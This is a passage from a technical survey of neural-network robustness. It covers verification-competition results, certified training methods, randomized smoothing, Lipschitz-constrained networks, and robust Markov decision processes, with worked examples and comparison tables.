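A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition's two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed almost every problem with a known counterexample, so false proofs could easily have gone unnoticed. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 problems on three traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights, and no tool proved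 any property of these classifiers.

Some of the other benchmarks covered broader properties. One required at least one box from a small version of the object detector YOLO to keep identifying the same object, and α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. α,β-CROWN also settled all 80 stability problems for a simulated quadrotor's controller.

The ACAS Xu benchmark gives the clearest measure of progress since 2017. It contains 186 combinations of the original networks and properties, including those on which Reluplex ran out of time. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

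## How certified training improved and where it stalled, from 2019

Tighter bounds usually make a worse training loss, even though they let a verifier prove more about a finished network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small MNIST network with five different relaxations, then certified each result with the relaxation used to train it, at ε = 0.3. They measured a relaxation's tightness by how many images it could prove safe on an ordinarily trained network as ε grew.

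| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals at unstable ReLUs only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes, equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The order is almost exactly reversed. Intervals came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network, and in the sixth CROWN-IBP beat them by only 0.7 percentage points.

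### Early attempts to use tighter bounds

CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses intervals to limit every hidden neuron and a single backward pass of CROWN to bound the final margin. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the network's depth instead of the square of the depth. On the small network from the first section, intervals already give exact limits for the only hidden layer, so CROWN-IBP returns CROWN's bound of −0.5 instead of −1.5.

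The full training method also moves gradually from these bounds to plain interval bounds as ε rises. This step, which the table above leaves out, often makes the method better than intervals alone. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 71.52% ordinary and 53.97% certified accuracy, compared with 70.16% and 50.02% for IBP in 2018.

COLT, from Balunović and Vechev's *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (2020), runs attacks inside the relaxation:

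1. Train the whole network against PGD attacks on the input box.
2. Freeze the first layer and compute a zonotope containing everything it can output for that box.
3. Run PGD inside the zonotope, and train the remaining layers on the harmful point it finds.
4. Freeze the next layer and repeat.

Some points in the zonotope correspond to no real image. Training on them makes the later layers more tolerant of the relaxation's errors, which would otherwise cause a proof to fail. COLT reached 78.4% ordinary and 60.5% certified accuracy at 2/255, a large improvement, but training layer by layer is slow.

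### Why loose intervals train well

A strictly tighter relaxation can prove everything a looser one proves, so a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with it. Since hBox is strictly tighter than intervals and still did worse, Jovanović and colleagues concluded that the problem lies in the optimisation. They attributed it to jumps in the loss and sensitivity to the weights.

CROWN's lower line for an unstable ReLU is either 0 or z, whichever leaves the smaller gap, and a tiny change in a weight can switch it from one to the other. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, illustrate this with a single neuron:

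y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1

For every w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1, and interval arithmetic gives exactly that. CROWN also gives 1 when w is at most 0. Just above 0, its lower line switches and the bound becomes w, so the bound drops from 1 to almost 0 and returns to 1 only when w reaches 1. An optimiser maximising the bound from just above 0 will increase w, although a tiny decrease to 0 would raise the bound by almost 1.

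Sensitivity comes from slopes such as u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on the weights. These fractions compound across layers, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials in the weight change. For a network with two ReLU layers and 100 neurons in every layer, the formula from Jovanović and colleagues gives a degree of up to 60,000. This is a worst case, but such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck. Interval bounds, by contrast, are piecewise linear as the first layer's weights move along a line.

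Their best evidence about jumps comes from intervals they deliberately widened. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount. Another widened it by an amount that jumped as the weights changed but never exceeded the fixed amount, so its bounds were always tighter. With few jumps, the tighter version trained slightly better networks (81.8% certified accuracy versus 80.0%). When jumps were a thousand times as frequent, its certified accuracy fell to 57.0%, even though its bounds were still tighter than those of the fixed version.

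Balauca and colleagues tested the explanation from the other side, by removing the jumps. They averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns every jump into a slope. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, checked afterwards with a complete verifier, the order reversed:

| Relaxation | Ordinary gradient, certified | Smoothed loss, certified |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23% | 87.02% |
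| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.53% |

Smoothing did not solve the problem for large perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN with smoothing certified 22.19%, while ordinary interval training certified 25.72%. The smoothing method in that test estimates gradients crudely, which may explain part of the shortfall. A version that needs less compute worked well on a five-layer network at 2/255, but CROWN's bounds took too much compute for the seven-layer network used for most record results. Balauca and colleagues concede that jumps and sensitivity may not be the only causes of the problem.

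### What intervals can prove in principle

Two theorems concern the limits of interval arithmetic, whatever the optimiser. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proved the first, which is that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has almost exact interval bounds on every box in the region. The theorem sets no limit on the network's size and does not guarantee that training on examples will find it.

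The small network gives a simple illustration for one box. Replace its margin m with

0.5 + ReLU(m − 0.5)

Inside the box, m is never below 0.5, so the extra neuron does not change the output there. Interval arithmetic puts m between −1.5 and 2.5, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2 and the new margin between 0.5 and 2.5. These bounds on the new margin are exact. The extra neuron lets interval arithmetic certify the network, but choosing it required already knowing the true minimum of m. The new margin is also positive everywhere, including at (2, 0), which the original network assigns to the other class.

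In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), the same three researchers proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. They proved a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, they constructed a set of points at distance 2 from each other for which intervals cannot prove any such network robust at that radius. The boxes around these points do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists.

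The general theorems do not conflict, because Baader and colleagues choose a network to suit a given function, whereas the three-point theorem concerns a network that is already fixed and shows that some specification exists for it that interval analysis cannot prove. Neither result settles how well intervals can do on CIFAR-10 with a network of ordinary size.

### Training between attack and proof

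By 2023 the leading methods no longer used a proved bound as the training loss. Complete verifiers had become good enough to finish proofs that interval bounds could not, so a network only had to be close to provable when training ended. The new losses lie between the loss under attack and the verified loss, so they constrain the weights less.

SABR applies intervals to a small part of the perturbation set. It runs PGD to find a harmful point, then places a box of radius λε around it, with λ between 0 and 1, moving the centre inwards if necessary so that the small box stays inside the full one:

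SABR loss = verified loss over the small box

MTL-IBP (2024) mixes the two losses directly:

MTL-IBP loss = α × verified loss + (1 − α) × loss under attack

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) identifies expressivity as the property that matters in a training loss. An expressive loss must move continuously from the loss under attack to the verified loss, without decreasing, as the parameter α rises from 0 to 1. Users can then set α according to how much provability they want.

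Neither formula gives a proof. Suppose SABR is applied to the small network with λ = 0.1. If PGD ends at (1, 0), the small box has its centre at (0.9, 0), and intervals give a margin of at least 0.3. This is much closer to the true minimum of 0.5 than the −1.5 that intervals give for the full box. But if PGD gets stuck at (−0.5, 0), where both ReLUs are off, intervals give a margin of at least 2.5 for the small box. That bound is correct for the small box but leaves 99% of the full box unchecked.

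One of MTL-IBP's terms covers the full box, but averaging it with the loss under attack removes the guarantee. If the network's constant is 1.5 instead of 2.5, the network is wrong along the edge x₁ = 1 and the verified loss is 2.58. If PGD gets stuck again, the loss under attack is 0.20, and with α = 0.1 the mixture is 0.44, below the true worst-case loss of 0.97. A mixture below 0.69 therefore doesn't prove the classification correct, as a verified loss below 0.69 would.

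The best value of α can be very small. Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 for a similar loss on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Lowering α raised ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack across the whole range. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but below a certain point the verifier could prove far fewer images safe.

### What fairer comparisons found

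Researchers proposing a new method usually compared their results with figures copied from older papers, which had used different verifiers and less tuning. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) put six certified training methods into one library and tuned them all on the same seven-layer network. They also corrected faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using averages over a group of images. Almost every method improved, but the older ones often improved more. In the previously published results for MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified than the best recent method did. After fair tuning, the difference was 2.48%.

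Kaulen and colleagues objected that even this comparison reduced each method to a single network. Ordinary and certified accuracy pull against each other, so one method can look better only because its designers chose a different balance. They ran 300 tuning trials per method and benchmark, using an optimiser that looked for the whole curve of best trade-offs. The table compares published results on CIFAR-10 with some of theirs, giving ordinary accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

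| Method and ε | Earlier paper | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2/255 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| SABR, 2/255 | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| IBP, 8/255 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
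| CROWN-IBP, 8/255 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR, 8/255 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

At 2/255 the newer methods are clearly better, although tuning CROWN-IBP removed much of its disadvantage. That disadvantage arose partly because later researchers had dropped the gradual shift from ordinary to verified loss that Gowal and colleagues used in 2018. At 8/255 all four methods certify about 35%, and each contributes networks to the combined curve of best trade-offs. The newer methods mainly add a few points of ordinary accuracy there.

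All these figures probably overestimate performance on new images. Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings by their results on the test set. When they chose settings on a separate validation set, every trade-off curve at 2/255 was worse, and so was almost every one at 8/255. The validation set took a fifth of the training images, so some of the drop could be due to having less training data.

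### The classifiers of 2026

Ladner and colleagues list six classifiers that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for the 2026 verification competition. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The wide versions of the classifiers have the same seven layers but more channels in each.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
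| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Since IBP in 2018, certified accuracy at 2/255 has risen by 16 percentage points and ordinary accuracy by 13. At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by 3.5 points and ordinary accuracy by 7.7.

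The timeouts suggest different obstacles at the two sizes. At 2/255, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be more robust than the standard one, though no one can prove it. A faster verifier could raise its certified accuracy considerably. At 8/255, the standard network's certified accuracy would reach only 36.83% even if every timed-out case proved robust, so any large gain has to come from training.

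Proving these figures takes a lot of computation. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks on Kaulen and colleagues' trade-off curve at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the curve unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than raise the time limit to prove a few more cases.

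### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks classify clean images much more accurately than certified ones. Two methods from 2026 are meant to transfer some of that accuracy to certified networks through distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher.

De Palma's CC-Dist trains a student network to match a teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design. It sees the clean image, while the student sees an attacked one. The method also computes interval bounds on the student's features. It penalises the squared distance between the teacher's features and a mixture of the student's attacked features and their bounds, and adds this penalty to a loss that, like MTL-IBP's, lies between the loss under attack and a certified upper bound on the worst-case loss.

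AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, compares the networks' final probabilities instead:

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on the clean image, student on the attacked image) + α × verified loss

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss always falls as the margin grows. The KL term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so it does not push the margin up without limit. Only the verified loss uses intervals.

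The next table gives ordinary and certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP figures in its second column come from CTBench.

| Dataset and ε | MTL-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

CC-Dist mainly improves ordinary accuracy, by almost eight points on TinyImageNet. AD-CERT gives slightly more certified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues ran both methods with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT led by 5.40 points in certified accuracy at 2/255, but they acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist might narrow the gap.

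Careful tuning without a teacher has improved results at least as much as distillation. Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet with MTL-IBP, more than either distillation method, at 39.75% ordinary accuracy. The competition's standard network at 2/255 also beats both distillation methods on certified and ordinary accuracy. Distillation might still improve these results, since the two approaches can be combined.

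### Rival explanations of the stall

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps about 75% accuracy under attack at 8/255, more than twice the certified record for networks of this kind. Much of that gap comes from larger networks and extra training data. On the seven-layer network, the strongest adversarial training that Mao and colleagues tested kept 42.48% accuracy under attack, about seven points above the best certified figure. Certified training loses more in ordinary accuracy, which was 78.95% for the adversarially trained network but is below 60% for the certified ones.

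One explanation is that intervals restrict the weights too much. Mao and colleagues measured how close interval bounds were to the exact bounds on a locally linear version of each network. At small ε, the methods with the loosest intervals always had the highest certified accuracy, which suggests that less restriction is better. At large ε, all the networks had much tighter intervals, and looser intervals no longer reliably gave higher certified accuracy, so relaxing the restriction is not enough on its own.

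Inactive neurons could also reduce accuracy. Interval training tends to switch neurons off, because a neuron that stays at zero adds nothing to the width of later intervals. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept more neurons active when ε was larger, but none of the certified methods did. However, on MNIST at ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP and were still more accurate, so inactivity is not always harmful.

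Some images may be harder to certify than others. At ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues found 452 MNIST digits that none of their six certified networks could be shown to classify robustly. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been zero. They found similar patterns with other datasets, network designs and verifiers. But all six training methods rely on intervals, so the shared failures could reflect a shared weakness in training as well as the difficulty of the images.

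SortNet, a different kind of network that limits how much its output can change when its input changes, has passed the 35% mark. It certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with 54.84% ordinary accuracy. It does much worse than the best ReLU networks at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, but its result shows that the plateau at 8/255 is not a limit on certified classifiers in general.

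## Certificates from random noise and from bounded sensitivity, from 2019

The verifiers and training methods described so far follow a perturbation set through the network neuron by neuron, which becomes slow or imprecise as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids this by classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking a majority vote, and Lipschitz networks avoid it with a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change.

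De Palma notes that both methods work best for ℓ2 perturbation sets, which limit the length of the change. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With values between 0 and 1, a change of length 1 could move one value from 0 to 1, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

### A vote over noisy copies

Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues proposed smoothing as a provable defence in 2018. They derived a loose bound from differential privacy, a theory of using random noise to hide individual records. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible bound for Gaussian noise.

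The method starts from any classifier, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, many times over, and returns the label that the base classifier gives most often. If that label's true share of the votes is p, and p is more than half, no change shorter than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

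Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.33, so σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 give R ≈ 1.16. More noise raises R if p stays the same, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p.

The proof considers every base classifier that could have produced the share p:

1. Suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too.
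2. The label's share falls furthest if the base classifier's errors all lie as far as possible in the direction of δ. In the worst case, the base classifier is therefore linear, with a boundary at right angles to δ.
3. This boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the move, the label's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the length of δ.
4. The share stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

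Since the worst case covers all possible base classifiers, the proof needs no information about the network's size or design.

With the small network from the first section as the base classifier and σ = 0.5, about 99.36% of noisy copies of (0, 0) get the correct label, so R is about 1.245. The original network's nearest error, at (1.25, 0), is only slightly further away than R because the network's boundary there is a straight line perpendicular to the shortest harmful change, as in the worst case.

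### How many copies a certificate needs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then 100,000 new copies to count how often that label appears. It computes a lower confidence limit on p from the count and uses that limit in the formula. If the limit is not above one half, the program abstains. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the limit is about 0.990 and the radius is again about 1.16.

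They set the failure probability to 0.1%. This is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise leads the program to report too large a radius, not the share of attacks that succeed. If the limit on p is correct, no attack within the radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Across 10,000 certified images, however, up to ten false certificates would be expected. Running the program repeatedly and keeping the largest radius would invalidate the guarantee.

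The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest radius the program can report at σ = 0.5 is:

| Noisy copies | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

On ImageNet, one certificate took 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

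Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, using full-size images and a standard 50-layer network. No method that analysed the network itself had yet been shown to work at that scale.

### Training the smoothed classifier against attacks

Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on images with added noise. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) replaced this training method with a robust optimisation problem, in which the inner maximisation searches for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier.

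For each training image, PGD searches within an ℓ2 ball for a change that lowers the correct label's average probability over several noisy copies. Training then uses noisy copies of the attacked image. An earlier, ineffective attack maximised the average loss over the copies instead. That average can rise sharply when the model is extremely wrong on a few copies, even though each copy has only one vote.

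On ImageNet, the new training raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 37% to 45% at radius 1, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by up to 16 points. Training with attacks on the base classifier alone gave noticeably lower certified accuracy. PGD may miss the worst change without weakening the guarantee, because the certificate comes from a separate vote after training.

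### Removing the noise first

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) made it possible to certify an existing classifier without retraining it, by placing a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser and classifier together form a new base classifier, so Cohen's theorem applies unchanged. The first denoisers were not very good, and the method certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing Gaussian noise, proved to be much better denoisers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier without training either. For each noisy copy, their program finds the step of the diffusion process with the same amount of noise, rescales the copy to match, and has the model estimate the clean image in one pass. Running the process step by step gave lower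 accuracy, probably because each step adds a little new noise and destroys information about the original.

The one-step estimate still differs from the original image by σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, therefore fine-tuned the classifier on difficult cases. They started from random noise, changed it in the direction that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, and trained on the result.

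The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 500 |
| Salman and colleagues | 56% | 45% | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 1,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 100 |

The last row is uncertain, because a score on 100 images has a margin of error of about nine points. Hedayatnia and colleagues also ran Carlini's method with ordinary fine-tuning, which certified 68% of images at radius 0.5 and 59% at radius 1, so they improved on it by six images and five images respectively.

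These results require a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying one image takes 1.5 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, processing the 10,000 noisy copies for one certificate would take more than four hours.

### Limiting a network's sensitivity

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this gives a certificate from a single run of the network. If L applies to the whole list of class scores, measured by ℓ2 length, no change shorter than

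R = margin / (√2 × L)

can alter the predicted class. The √2 is there because the margin is a difference between two scores, and both can move at once.

Smoothing fits the same pattern. Cohen and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. It is positive when the label has a majority, and dividing it by 1/σ gives σΦ⁻¹(p). Adding noise therefore limits the sensitivity of any classifier, while a Lipschitz network has the limit built into its layers.

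*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) notes that computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard. The usual alternative is to multiply the layers' constants. In the small network, the first layer multiplies every length by √2, the ReLUs never increase a distance, and the final sum multiplies it by at most √2, so the margin's constant is at most 2. Since this constant already applies to the margin, the formula needs no extra √2, and the radius at (0, 0) is 2.5/2 = 1.25, exactly the distance to the nearest error.

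The product is usually much too large. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. Ten such pairs would give a product of about a million. Orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect, avoid this problem because they preserve every length, so each has a constant of 1 and so does their product.

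A small constant is useful only if the margins are large. Training can encourage large margins by subtracting √2 × L × ε from the correct class's score before computing the loss. An input change of length ε can reduce the correct class's lead over any other class by at most that amount, so the resulting loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training with intervals also minimises such a bound, but this method needs only one subtraction to obtain it.

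### A network of rotations and shifts

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built a network with constant 1 and up to two billion parameters. Each block works on a grid of positions, with a list of numbers (channels) at each position:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply each position's channels by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift some of the channels one position up, down, left or right, wrapping round at the edges.
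4. Multiply by the transpose of R, which reverses the rotation, then by another orthogonal matrix, and add constants.
5. Replace a fixed share of the channels with their absolute values.

The first four steps preserve the distance between any two inputs, and taking absolute values cannot increase it. Stacking any number of blocks therefore keeps the constant at 1. The shifts replace the convolutions of ordinary image networks. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps at the edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

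An ordinary training step adds a small amount to each weight, so the matrices would soon stop being orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation that lowers the loss. It approximates this rotation to save time, and after each pass through the data it replaces the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Brau and colleagues warn that such numerical shortcuts can affect the guarantee, and other researchers have built a machine-checked certifier because of this risk.

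On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network, and its clean accuracy was 41.0%. A version trained for the smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) reached 41.2% certified and 57.0% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy was only half a point higher than that of BRONet, an 86-million-parameter network, although BRONet's training also included synthetic images. On CIFAR-10 with synthetic images, LipNeXt reached 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 and 92.7% clean accuracy.

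Smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images at radius 1, but it needs thousands of runs of the network for each certificate, while the method of Hu and colleagues needs only one. The Lipschitz approach also rules out standard transformers, because ordinary attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no modified transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

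### Differences from a verifier's proof

A smoothing certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Suppose a base classifier with one input is wrong only between 0.1 and 0.101. With σ = 0.5, fewer than 0.1% of noisy copies of the input 0 land in that strip, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of about 1.58 at 0. The base classifier still has an error 0.1 away, which a verifier analysing it would find. The guarantee therefore requires using the smoothed classifier, which is slower. Even then, a real system can only approximate the smoothed classifier's vote over noisy copies, and an attacker can try to make that vote so close that the system abstains.

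A verifier's proof also involves no randomness, whereas a smoothing certificate depends on properly random noise and has a failure probability that can be very small but never zero. A Lipschitz certificate has no such failure probability and, like a verifier's proof, applies to the network itself rather than to a smoothed version. However, the Lipschitz calculation is incomplete, so it can fail to certify an input that is robust. Neither smoothing nor a Lipschitz bound produces a counterexample when an input is not robust, as a complete verifier would.

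### Balls and boxes

Most of the certified accuracies in earlier sections concern ℓ∞ boxes, where every pixel value can change by up to ε. With d pixel values, the corners of such a box are ε√d from its centre, so a certified ℓ2 radius of R covers the whole box only if ε is at most R/√d. The small network has just two inputs, but the corners of its box are still about 1.41 from the centre, beyond both the smoothing radius of 1.245 and the Lipschitz radius of 1.25. Neither certificate therefore covers the whole box, although the case-by-case proof showed that all of it is safe.

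A full-size ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so if all of them may change, a radius of 1 guarantees safety only for changes of up to about 0.66/255 per value. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian smoothing, the vote share alone cannot certify a larger box, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote share gives a smoothed classifier that fails. They also note that larger images tolerate more noise. An image four times as wide and high may allow a σ four times as large, but √d also grows fourfold, so the guaranteed change per value stays about the same.

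On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, the conversion works well for small boxes. A box with ε = 2/255 needs a radius of 0.435, at which Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images with 86.2% clean accuracy. The standard network in the 2026 verification competition has 66.04% certified accuracy for the same box, and its certificates don't carry smoothing's probability of failure. A box with ε = 8/255 needs a radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues' best result at radius 1.75 was 25%, about ten points below interval-based training's result for that box.

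## Planning with uncertain probabilities, from 2005

A robustness certificate covers a network's answer to one input. A robot, a treatment plan or a communication protocol goes through many steps, each of which has a partly random outcome and affects what can happen next. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′) of moving to each next state s′ that depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

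The value V(s) of a state is the highest total reward that any policy can expect from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)]

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Value iteration starts with a guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. If the only aim is to reach a goal, the rewards are zero, γ is 1, the goal has value 1 and failure has value 0. V(s) is then the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from s.

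### The robust Bellman equation

The probabilities usually come from limited data, and small errors in them can change which policy is best. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently developed a robust version, and both papers appeared in journals in 2005. Each state and action now has a set U(s, a) of possible probability distributions instead of a single one:

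V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′)]

This is the robust counterpart of the Bellman equation. Researchers describe the inner minimum as an imaginary opponent, called nature, picking the worst distribution in the set.

Suppose a drone tries to land. Each try succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and ends in a crash with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Otherwise the drone tries again. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), describes a quick way to find the worst distribution when the probabilities are given as intervals. The method starts every outcome at its lowest allowed probability, then assigns what remains, filling the worst outcome to its limit before moving to the next worst. Here success starts at 0.6 and a crash at 0.1, which leaves 0.3. Adding 0.2 to the crash probability brings it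 to its limit, and the last 0.1 goes to trying again. If V is the estimated probability of eventually landing, the worst-case update is therefore V → 0.6 + 0.1V. In the best case it is V → 0.8 + 0.1V.

| Step | Lower limit, starting from V = 0 | Upper limit, starting from V = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.666 | 0.889 |
| Exact value | 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.667 | 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.889 |

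The lower limits rise towards the exact worst case and never pass it, so the second step is enough to prove that the drone lands with probability at least 0.65. A guarantee of at least 0.7 is not provable, because the intervals allow a drone that lands with probability 0.667. The real drone may still do better than 0.7. If the true probabilities are at the midpoints of the intervals, it lands with probability 0.7/0.9, or about 0.778.

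A second landing site gives the drone only one try, which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 1 and otherwise ends in a crash. A planner that uses midpoints chooses this site, because its 0.8 chance of success is higher than the first site's 0.778. A robust planner chooses the first site, because its worst-case chance of success is 0.667, compared with 0.6 at the second.

Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded that, for suitable sets, robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". In Iyengar's tests, however, robust value iteration took about twice as long as ordinary value iteration with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000 states (650 seconds against 136), though the code was not optimised.

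### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation assumes that the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. This assumption, called (s,a)-rectangularity, allows each worst case to be calculated separately, but it can combine worst cases that cannot occur together, as interval bounds do in a neural network.

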